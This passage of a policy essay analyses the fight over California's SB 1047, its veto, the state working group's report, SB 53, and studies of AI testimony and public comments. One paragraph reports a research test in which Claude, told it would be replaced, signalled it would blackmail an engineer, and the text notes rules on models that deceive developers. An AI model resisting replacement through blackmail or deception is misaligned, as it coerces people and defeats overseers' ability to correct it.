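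The amendments did not satisfy CalChamber either. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, a partisan account from February 2025, calls the removal of the perjury penalty a change "on the periphery". It argues that no amendments would have been enough, because the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Sabatier and Weible's distinction between core and secondary beliefs fits the two positions well. Anthropic accepted the idea of regulating frontier models but wanted different terms (a secondary disagreement), whereas CalChamber rejected the idea itself (a core one).

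### Three contested claims

Opponents said that developers risked prison, that open-weight models would need a shutdown switch, and that the bill would cover start-ups. The table shows the bill's provisions on each point at three stages.

| Version | Criminal penalty | Shutdown requirement | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Senate Judiciary Committee | Perjury, for a false certificate | The model, with "all copies and derivative models" | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no minimum cost |
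| June, after the Assembly privacy committee | Perjury, as before | The model, and any derivatives the developer controls | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; very large fine-tuning runs at any cost |
| August, as passed | None for perjury | Models the developer controls | Computing thresholds plus $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |

**Prison.** *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated campaign page from the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, says that developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. That was accurate until 15 August. The page also suggests that a developer who failed to foresee every misuse could face a perjury charge. It quotes a column by Dean Ball, a policy researcher, who imagined an investigation after a hacker used a chatbot to write a phishing email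 and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. Such an investigation was conceivable, but a perjury conviction would have required the developer to have knowingly made a false statement. The April text also protected developers who made an honest mistake, provided that they reported it promptly and stopped running the model.

Wiener's denial that the bill threatened anyone with prison, which the same page mentions, was also too sweeping, because an executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could have gone to prison under the earlier versions. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10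 million for a first violation.

**A kill switch for open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't control it. In April, Senate committee staff described the bill's kill switch as the ability to stop the model and all its copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices", which gave readers good reason to worry. By early June the bill contained an exception for certain standard licences, but CalChamber complained that it was very hard to interpret, and the wording supports that complaint.

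The Assembly committee then limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and its definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, so the claim was wrong from then on. Li argued in August that people would hesitate to build on models a developer could switch off. That was a real risk for businesses that used a model hosted by its developer, but not for those who had downloaded their own copy.

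Opponents had a stronger case on developers' responsibility for what other people did with a model. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for modified versions until someone had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a new covered model. Assembly committee staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of every modified version below that limit. They cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training data.

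The $10 million threshold added in August left the original developer responsible for modifications costing less than that, although the developer now had to show only reasonable care. CalChamber overstates the effect when it says this "effectively foreclosed" the release of large open models, since developers did not have to guarantee that no harm would occur. But Meta could not have known in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and might well have released less. Bengio's answer was that an open release cannot be undone, so a developer should do more beforehand than forbid illegal use in its terms of service. People who accept that argument will see deterring some releases as the purpose of the law.

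**Start-ups.** The April text had no minimum cost, and its clause on similar performance could have covered cheaper models as training became more efficient. Opponents were right to raise this, although only a handful of companies could afford 10^26 operations at the time. The $100 million minimum added later excluded nearly all start-ups, though not those with enormous funding, such as Anthropic. Chamber of Progress claims on its page that the bill favoured derivative models, which it associates with large companies, over the foundational models that start-ups need. The reverse is usually true, since large companies train most foundational models and small ones adapt them.

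The remaining argument was that the bill would indirectly affect start-ups that build on large developers' models. This argument is serious, but it depends on how those developers would have responded to the bill, whose duties would not have applied to the start-ups themselves.

### Where supporters overstated their case

To correct misconceptions about the bill, Assembly committee staff wrote that its requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. This was wrong. According to their own summary of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, whatever it cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a run of that size would cost about $30 million. The exception mattered little in 2024, because such a run would have used more computing power than the whole training of any model then in existence. The August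 amendments gave fine-tuning its own minimum cost.

Wiener made a larger mistake in his July reply to a16z and Y Combinator. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety and a catastrophe followed. The June text also let the attorney general sue over an "imminent risk or threat to public safety", and a court could order the model deleted. The August amendments narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, which would have been unnecessary if Wiener's description had been right.

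Supporters also said that the bill merely put existing promises into law. Wiener described it this way, calling it a "commonsense measure", according to ASIS's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Seven companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise without penalty, and the promises did not include a legal ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Hendrycks was more accurate in saying that the bill would turn existing practice into law, so that a future administration could not simply cancel it.

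### Were the harms theoretical?

Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill dealt in "speculative fiction" with "no basis in reality". CalChamber later said, more mildly, that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued that the science of AI safety was underdeveloped and that the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as misinformation and discrimination.

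Supporters agreed with part of this. Wiener said that current models did not have hazardous capabilities. Assembly committee staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and described the bill as aimed at models "not yet known to exist". Supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about whether to legislate before such models arrived.

Senate committee staff answered Chamber of Progress by citing warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies themselves. Those warnings are enough to refute "no basis in reality", at least as a description of expert opinion, but signatures do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's estimate of one to three years was more specific, though readers of the letter had to trust the company's interpretation of its own work.

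Staff also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that AI develops faster than governments can legislate, so a law that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. If so, calling a risk theoretical is a weak objection, because any preventive law deals with something that hasn't happened yet. Lofgren's point about the science is harder to answer, because if nobody can reliably test for a dangerous capability, a law that requires such tests may impose costs without making anyone safer.

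### How talking points travelled

Some arguments barely changed from one document to the next. CalChamber's catch-22 passage appears in both the April and June analyses in nearly the same words, with the exemption's name updated. Assembly committee staff reprinted several pages of the Senate analysis, including the extinction statement and the think tank's warning. A legislator who read both documents might have mistaken the repeated material for new evidence.

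Supporters of the bill trace the open-source argument from a16z to Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The later steps are well documented. Li made the argument in *Fortune*, and both a letter from members of Congress and Pelosi's statement cited her prominently. The evidence that Li got the argument from a16z is weaker. Supporters point out that a16z had invested in her start-up, which neither her article nor the congressional statements mentioned. Readers should have known about the investment, but it does not show where she got her opinion. CalChamber was making the same objection to the Assembly committee by mid-June, so a16z was not the only possible source.

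Another argument reappeared in the veto. In April, almost six months earlier, the CalChamber coalition wrote that the bill's definition of covered models was both too broad and too narrow, because small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Newsom's objection about a false sense of security was similar, but it is unknown whether he got it from the coalition. Some supporters of the bill complained after the veto that nobody held this view, although the coalition had already stated it. CalChamber was not asking for rules on small models, since it opposes regulating models of any size.

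### The final votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among those who voted for it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, when its requirements for developers were stricter in several respects. The campaign against the bill may have changed some minds, but the vote totals alone cannot separate its effect from that of party loyalty or objections to particular amendments.

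Both sides then turned to the governor. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Many were contradicting their own employers, which made them unusually credible, although they were a small and self-selected part of the workforce. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 Hollywood figures also backed the bill, bringing publicity rather than technical knowledge. Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed it, which made a veto easier for a Democratic governor to defend.

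Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

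## How much evidence should lawmakers have before they act?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he also wanted any state law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". At the time, no frontier model had caused a catastrophe that anyone could study. Newsom left open what counts as evidence about a harm that hasn't happened yet, so lawmakers have had to address that question in later bills.

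### What the veto message asked for

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase or say what finding would have been enough. "Trajectory" suggests a projection of where the technology is heading, which requires looking beyond past harms. But he also praised federal guidance on "demonstrable risks" and the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks", phrases that suggest a stricter standard. A legislator drafting the next bill could not tell from the message whether a good forecast would be enough.

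Newsom also objected that the rule fit the risk poorly. He wanted it to depend on where a system is used, whether it makes critical decisions and whether it handles sensitive data, rather than on cost and computing power. His warning about small but dangerous models is plausible, but it is a forecast, and he cited no evidence for it.

In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that leading AI experts had helped to craft it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it is not an analysis of where AI is heading. Wiener also complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but a bill can do both if its threshold measures danger poorly.

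Newsom announced that he would have the missing analysis done. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was working on it with researchers and industry leaders, including Fei-Fei Li, who had argued publicly against SB 1047 the month before.

### How the working group wrote its report

Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft of their report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 outside reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that anyone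 can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The group also invited public comments and received more than 60, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters did not understand what "evidence-based policy" could mean when the companies held most of the evidence. Others thought the comparison with tobacco companies was unfair, because AI developers already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. Several pointed out that the market for third-party evaluation was immature and had no agreed standards. Commenters agreed that computing thresholds had serious flaws, but disagreed about almost everything else to do with them.

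In response, the group added new findings on AI risks, strengthened its criticism of thresholds based on computing power alone, and discussed whether forced disclosure might violate the First Amendment. It also put more weight on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports would not bury the serious ones. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so readers can't tell whose comments led to which changes.

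The final report takes no position on any bill and provides only part of the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. Bommasani and colleagues describe how far models had advanced since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a question-and-answer test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. For future progress, they rely on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science led by Bengio, which found partial evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. Bommasani and colleagues do not estimate the probability of any catastrophe or when one might become possible.

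Much of the working group's newest evidence also came from documents that developers had chosen to publish about their own models. If the companies had stopped publishing them, the next working group would have had less evidence.

### Policy that produces evidence

In medicine, evidence-based policy often means relying on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues use the term more broadly for AI because the science of testing models is immature. The evidence they accept includes simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

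The nuclear example is less helpful for AI because physicists could predict the damage from a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and there is no comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. The example does show that observed harm isn't the only legitimate kind of evidence, although the veto message could be read to mean that it is.

Bommasani and colleagues then recommend what they call evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce information for later decisions. A lawmaker who doesn't know whether a danger is real can require developers to publish their safety practices, protect employees who raise concerns and set up a system for reporting incidents. The case for this rests partly on how little developers disclose. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they make public, the average was 31 percent for how they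 reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. (A low score shows secrecy, which is not the same as danger.)

The rest of the argument is historical. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and a 1954 study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The first federal rule took effect in 1966 and required only a mild one-sentence warning on each packet. Cigarette companies had confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A 1998 settlement with state and territory attorneys general cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

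But tobacco is an awkward example to use in support of a transparency law, because independent researchers had already published the main findings and Congress could have acted on them without seeing any internal documents. Publishing the companies' research sooner would have made their denials harder to sustain, but the delay had more to do with politics than with missing data. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone was not enough and also call for independent checks. Climate change is a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk, because scientists were predicting damage that had mostly not yet occurred.

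Both cases also come from a biased sample, since the warnings are already known to have been right. To learn how often early warnings about a technology are right, the group would have needed to include some that were wrong. Its examples of successful regulation don't fill that gap. The federal government required seat belts in new cars from 1968, after almost a decade of fact-finding, and they have since saved thousands of lives a year without ruining the car industry. But car crashes happened every day, so researchers had plenty to measure.

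### The argument for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want lawmakers to meet a high standard of evidence, but disputes their conclusion. One of them, a16z partner Martin Casado, argued in December 2024 that existing rules should stay in place until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or other software.

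Casado's marginal-risk test is sensible, and the California group recommends it too. A chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. But measuring marginal risk often requires access to unreleased models or to records of how people use models, and developers control both. Casado's standard is therefore much harder to meet if lawmakers also apply it to laws that would give outsiders this access.

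Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. They are right that a figure such as "10 percent" can't be calibrated, but the lack of past cases doesn't make the risk small. Someone who opposes a law because they think catastrophe is unlikely is also relying on an estimate.

The strongest argument for waiting is that an early law may regulate the wrong thing. Within months of the veto of SB 1047, for example, developers were getting large improvements by letting models use more computing power while answering questions, and less of the progress came from training. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that a strong model could be trained with less computing power than before. A law that judged danger by training alone would have started to become outdated almost immediately. SB 1047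 would have let a state board update which models it covered, but this could have corrected the mistake only if the board had kept up.

The California group's history of the internet supports this worry. Engineers designed the early network for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses proved very hard to remove later. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build in safety early. But a badly designed law can also be hard to remove, especially once companies have spent money complying with it.

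### The argument that waiting rewards secrecy

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased because the companies a law would regulate decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have let other researchers learn from the technical and institutional choices behind it. Developers have a reason to withhold such reports if lawmakers will act only on published evidence.

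They also argue that a good safety record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. But engineers had warned of the danger before that launch, so the case is also an example of people ignoring the evidence they had.

The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a model, for example by banning its release. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring a risk assessment. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the evidence. SB 1047's testing, record-keeping and audit requirements were process rules, while its ban on releasing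 a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. Newsom's demand for better evidence was therefore a stronger objection to the ban than to the process rules.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By its count, the European Union had fully met nine as of February 2025, and the United States had met one, by having a government AI safety institute.

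Casper and colleagues call the cost of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with society-wide risks, but they don't estimate it. The line between process and substance is also less firm than they suggest. One of their goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and a company that expects to compare badly will change its behavior. Casper and colleagues see that as a benefit, and they answer the slippery-slope objection by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But a developer that fears liability still has a rational reason to oppose the paperwork that would make it possible.

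Process rules produce good evidence only if companies record their problems honestly. Casper and colleagues themselves quote legal advice that warns firms against describing dangers in documents a court might later see. If a reporting duty is weakly enforced, lawmakers could receive reassuring documents that leave out those dangers.

The paper is least convincing when it compares its opponents with the tobacco industry. It prints three unlabelled statements calling for more evidence and invites readers to guess which is which. One is about tobacco from 1965, one is about climate from 1990, and one is from the letter against SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. The statements sound alike, but people would ask for more evidence in much the same way whether the danger was real or imaginary, so the resemblance doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong. The paper also presents Newsom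 as objecting to SB 1047 because the risks it addressed had not been observed, and leaves out his statement that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

### A middle position, and who holds it

In the 2024 essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers, including Li, Narayanan and Bommasani, proposed a compromise. They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, which implies a lower standard for cheap or reversible measures. They proposed four steps: classify the risks, study the marginal risk of each, classify the possible policies, and prepare a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues call these steps easy to agree with but "unworkably vague", because nobody could say when they had been completed. The criticism is fair, and "highly committal" is also vague, because a developer and a safety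 campaigner would disagree about whether it covers a compulsory audit.

The principle holds up better than the four steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disclosure law costs developers a total of $10 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would do $1 billion in damage. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point. A ban that costs $500 million a year would have to lower it by at least 50 points. The same evidence can therefore justify the disclosure law but not the ban.

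*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* appeared in *Science* in 2025 (cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues credit both this article and Casper and colleagues for the idea of evidence-generating policy, so the two camps had largely converged on transparency. They still disagreed about how much evidence a stricter rule needs.

The article is not independent support for the California report, because eight of its 20 authors worked on the report, including all three leaders of the working group and both lead writers. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI laws might affect. The five included Li and Percy Liang, who later became a senior adviser to the working group. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.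 The essay should have disclosed these ties, but the working group went on to recommend new disclosures from developers, which people trying to delay regulation would be unlikely to do.

### How SB 53 turned the report into law

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) states that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The bill implements some of them. The table compares the group's advice with the enacted text.

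| Advice in the California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Make safety practices public | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model |
| Have third parties check developers' claims | Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators; an earlier draft required audits from 2030 |
| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Covers employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |
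| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Avoid generic thresholds based on company size, don't rely on computing power alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Combines 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties; the Department of Technology recommends updates each year |

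The loss of the audits matters most, because the group's motto was "trust but verify" and audits were the main way to verify. Without them, SB 53 relies on a duty to be truthful. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

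Wiener also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. A developer must report a model that deceives it in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt, but most other near misses fall outside the definition. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition. But the law is meant to produce evidence about rare disasters, and it would produce more if it covered more near misses, because they happen more often than disasters.

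### The evidence in the committee's analysis

The committee's staff quote the California report throughout, including its passage on tobacco, and refer to it when explaining each main provision. On the risks, they cite the *International AI Safety Report*, developers' own safety documents and a series of experiments. To explain how a system can pursue a goal too literally, they use *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an enchanted broom floods a workshop by following orders.

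Some of these examples support the bill less well than staff imply. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and obtain instructions for making them, all within an hour. Staff don't mention a comparison group with only a search engine, which the marginal-risk test they quote elsewhere would require. In another study, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That was a specialised system rather than a frontier model, so the study is better evidence for Newsom's point about small models than for SB 53.

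Experiments on deception are more relevant to the bill. Staff describe a test in which Claude was told that it would soon be replaced and signalled that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. They note that such behaviour had appeared only in research settings and that experts disagreed about the danger, partly because there was little evidence. Their account is more careful than those either side usually gave of SB 1047.

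### Why a transparency bill met less resistance

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, among them the state's labour federation, the University of California, Common Sense Media and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that it would put into law what several leading developers already did. Five groups opposed it outright, including Chamber of Progress. Another four, including CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last changes.

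CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet also cited the California report, but against the bill. They quoted its warning that thresholds based on a developer's size are "generally undesirable", because a small company can build a dangerous model. The quotation is accurate and the objection is reasonable, since developers below the revenue threshold have much lighter duties. The report's other concern was that such thresholds would catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. That concern hardly applies here, because the bill also has a computing threshold.

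The trade associations' second use of the report was misleading. They objected to sending the state confidential summaries of risks from models that developers use internally, and claimed that the working group "warns against this level of disclosure". The passage they quoted is about revealing specific vulnerabilities to the public. In the same chapter, Bommasani and colleagues say that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk, provided that the government keeps it secure. The associations had good reason to ask about security, but the report did not support their claim that the working group warned against confidential disclosure to the state.

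The arguments had become narrower since SB 1047. Opponents now wrote about deadlines, redactions and a 60-day period to correct mistakes. This was partly because Wiener had removed what they disliked most, including the ban on releasing dangerous models and penalties tied to the cost of training. The working group probably also helped. Newsom had commissioned it, so vetoing a bill based on its advice would have been awkward for him, and opponents who quoted the group could hardly dismiss it.

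The votes changed less. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, but that was before the final report and the amendments based on it. The Assembly privacy committee later approved the bill 10 to 0. In September, the Senate passed the final text 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote on the final version of SB 1047. The clearest differences were in the industry's positions and the governor's decision.

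### When the evidence will arrive

Anyone can read and compare the safety frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires. The law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, but the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of them every year from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations on thresholds are due by the same date.

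The summaries will combine data from all developers without naming them, so legislators will not be able to see which company had a problem. Both sides can also easily misuse a low number of incidents, because it could mean that frontier models are safe, that developers failed to report, or that what went wrong did not meet the definition of an incident.

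## What do expert witnesses say, and what do public comments cite?

Until the first summaries under SB 53 arrive, policymakers mostly have to learn about frontier AI by asking people, and many of the best-informed people work for developers. Legislators question witnesses at hearings, and agencies request written comments. Two studies have examined these practices at the federal level, but neither deals with a particular frontier AI bill.

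### Who testified in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings run to 15 hours. The first three hearings dealt with rules for AI in general, and the witnesses included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

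Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but that depends on how one counts. Leach's list labels eight of the 21 simply as industry, three more, including Yoshua Bengio, as both researchers and industry, and another two as formerly in industry, for a total of 13. Leach's text gives ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the list. Three of the eight ran small companies that work on deepfakes, and their interests differ from OpenAI's. Reality Defender, for example, sells tools for detecting deepfakes and might gain customers from a law. The imbalance is clearer for civil society, since Leach classes nobody on the list as a current representative of it.

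Leach then looked for shared assumptions about AI in the testimony by grouping statements, usually about three lines of transcript each, into themes. This analysis drew on Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's argument that broad beliefs about technology affect how a society governs each new technology.

### What witnesses and senators took for granted

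The first assumption was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but said its current systems could not. At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Leach argues that such promises make present harms seem worth accepting. But people who want strict rules also promise large benefits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, made the largest promise, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

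Another assumption was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. According to Leach, industry puts these ideas forward and senators take them up, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got the metaphor from Dally's testimony. Leach also reads Blumenthal's doubt that a pause would happen as a refusal to consider laws that would slow or shape the technology. But Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush without enough law enforcers, which suggests that he wanted more enforcement.

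Leach calls the remaining theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build technology that carries American values, and that heavy regulation is foreign. Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake company, warned against China's "state-driven approach". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Altman did not want a new law to stop small companies, open-source projects or researchers. Opponents of SB 1047 used both Montgomery's and Altman's arguments the following year, so part of the case against the bill existed before Wiener introduced it. Leach omits that Altman also called safety requirements "vital" when he spoke to the Senate.

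Leach sees a contradiction between calling AI unstoppable and calling it so fragile that regulation would stall it. The two claims are consistent if the speaker means that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and that a strict law would only move the work abroad. That prediction about where companies and researchers would go needs its own evidence.

Anyone can check the quotations against the public transcripts, so there is little doubt that people said these things, but Leach doesn't count how often they said them. Leach reports no second coder and set out to find ideas that serve industry, so someone looking for warnings of disaster might have found different themes in the same 15 hours. The article quotes only five of the 21 witnesses, and none from the hearing with industry insiders, where one would expect a good deal of dissent. Reading transcripts also can't establish that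 witnesses influenced the senators, who may have arrived with the same opinions.

### Counting citations in 2,664 comments

A federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. Each request for comments has a public file called a docket. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies and counted what the commenters cited.

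The researchers began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664. Most of the dropped comments were under two pages long, and individuals wrote about four fifths of the short ones. The researchers also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns. Readers can therefore learn little about ordinary citizens from the results.

A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers compared its output with 101 documents they had annotated by hand. Nearly a fifth of the citations it extracted did not match theirs, and it missed between 10 and 19 percent of the citations in those documents. These errors matter less when comparing groups, unless the model handled some groups' formatting worse than others'. Just over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, a category that includes news articles and company blogs. A fifth were to research articles, slightly fewer to government documents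 and 6 percent to legal sources.

Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare comments of equal length. The regression also adjusts for some organisations and dockets producing more citations than others. The table gives the results relative to business, with citations per comment calculated from the model's baseline of about four for a business.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business (95% interval) | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, relative to business |
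|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| University | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Civil society | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The gap between business and the four groups below it in the table is solid, but the order of those four means little because none of the differences among them is statistically significant. Tran and colleagues put universities' rate of citing research at 7.84 times that of businesses in their text and 8.16 times in a chart. The coefficients in their appendix reproduce 7.84, so it is the safer figure, though the difference hardly matters given the interval of roughly 4.6 to 14.6 around the chart's figure. The absolute numbers are less dramatic than either ratio. By the same coefficients, a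 typical business cites about one research article for every four comments, and a typical university cites about eight for every four.

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, but cited research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally from experience while their associations make the legal case. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing associations with their own members.

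Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research. After Tran and colleagues adjusted for length and for differences between organisations, no type of commenter relied on preprints more than another. Of the 921 distinct preprints cited, 43.5 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest may still do so. The field moves so fast that commenters who avoided preprints would have to rely on old results, but an aide can't assume that a scientific paper cited in a comment has been peer reviewed.

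Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 54.8 percent of all the self-citations, an average of about 55 each. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter.

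Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but their data contradict this. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40.3 percent were their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. Businesses do differ in the share of their self-cited papers that were preprints, which was 64.1 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. The business figure is based on 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it only as a lead for further research.

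### Does industry bury regulators in information?

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of "information capture" through public comments alone, because businesses cited sources less than every other group except individuals. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term for an advantage that well-resourced participants gain in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical information. AI seems an obvious place to look for it, since developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

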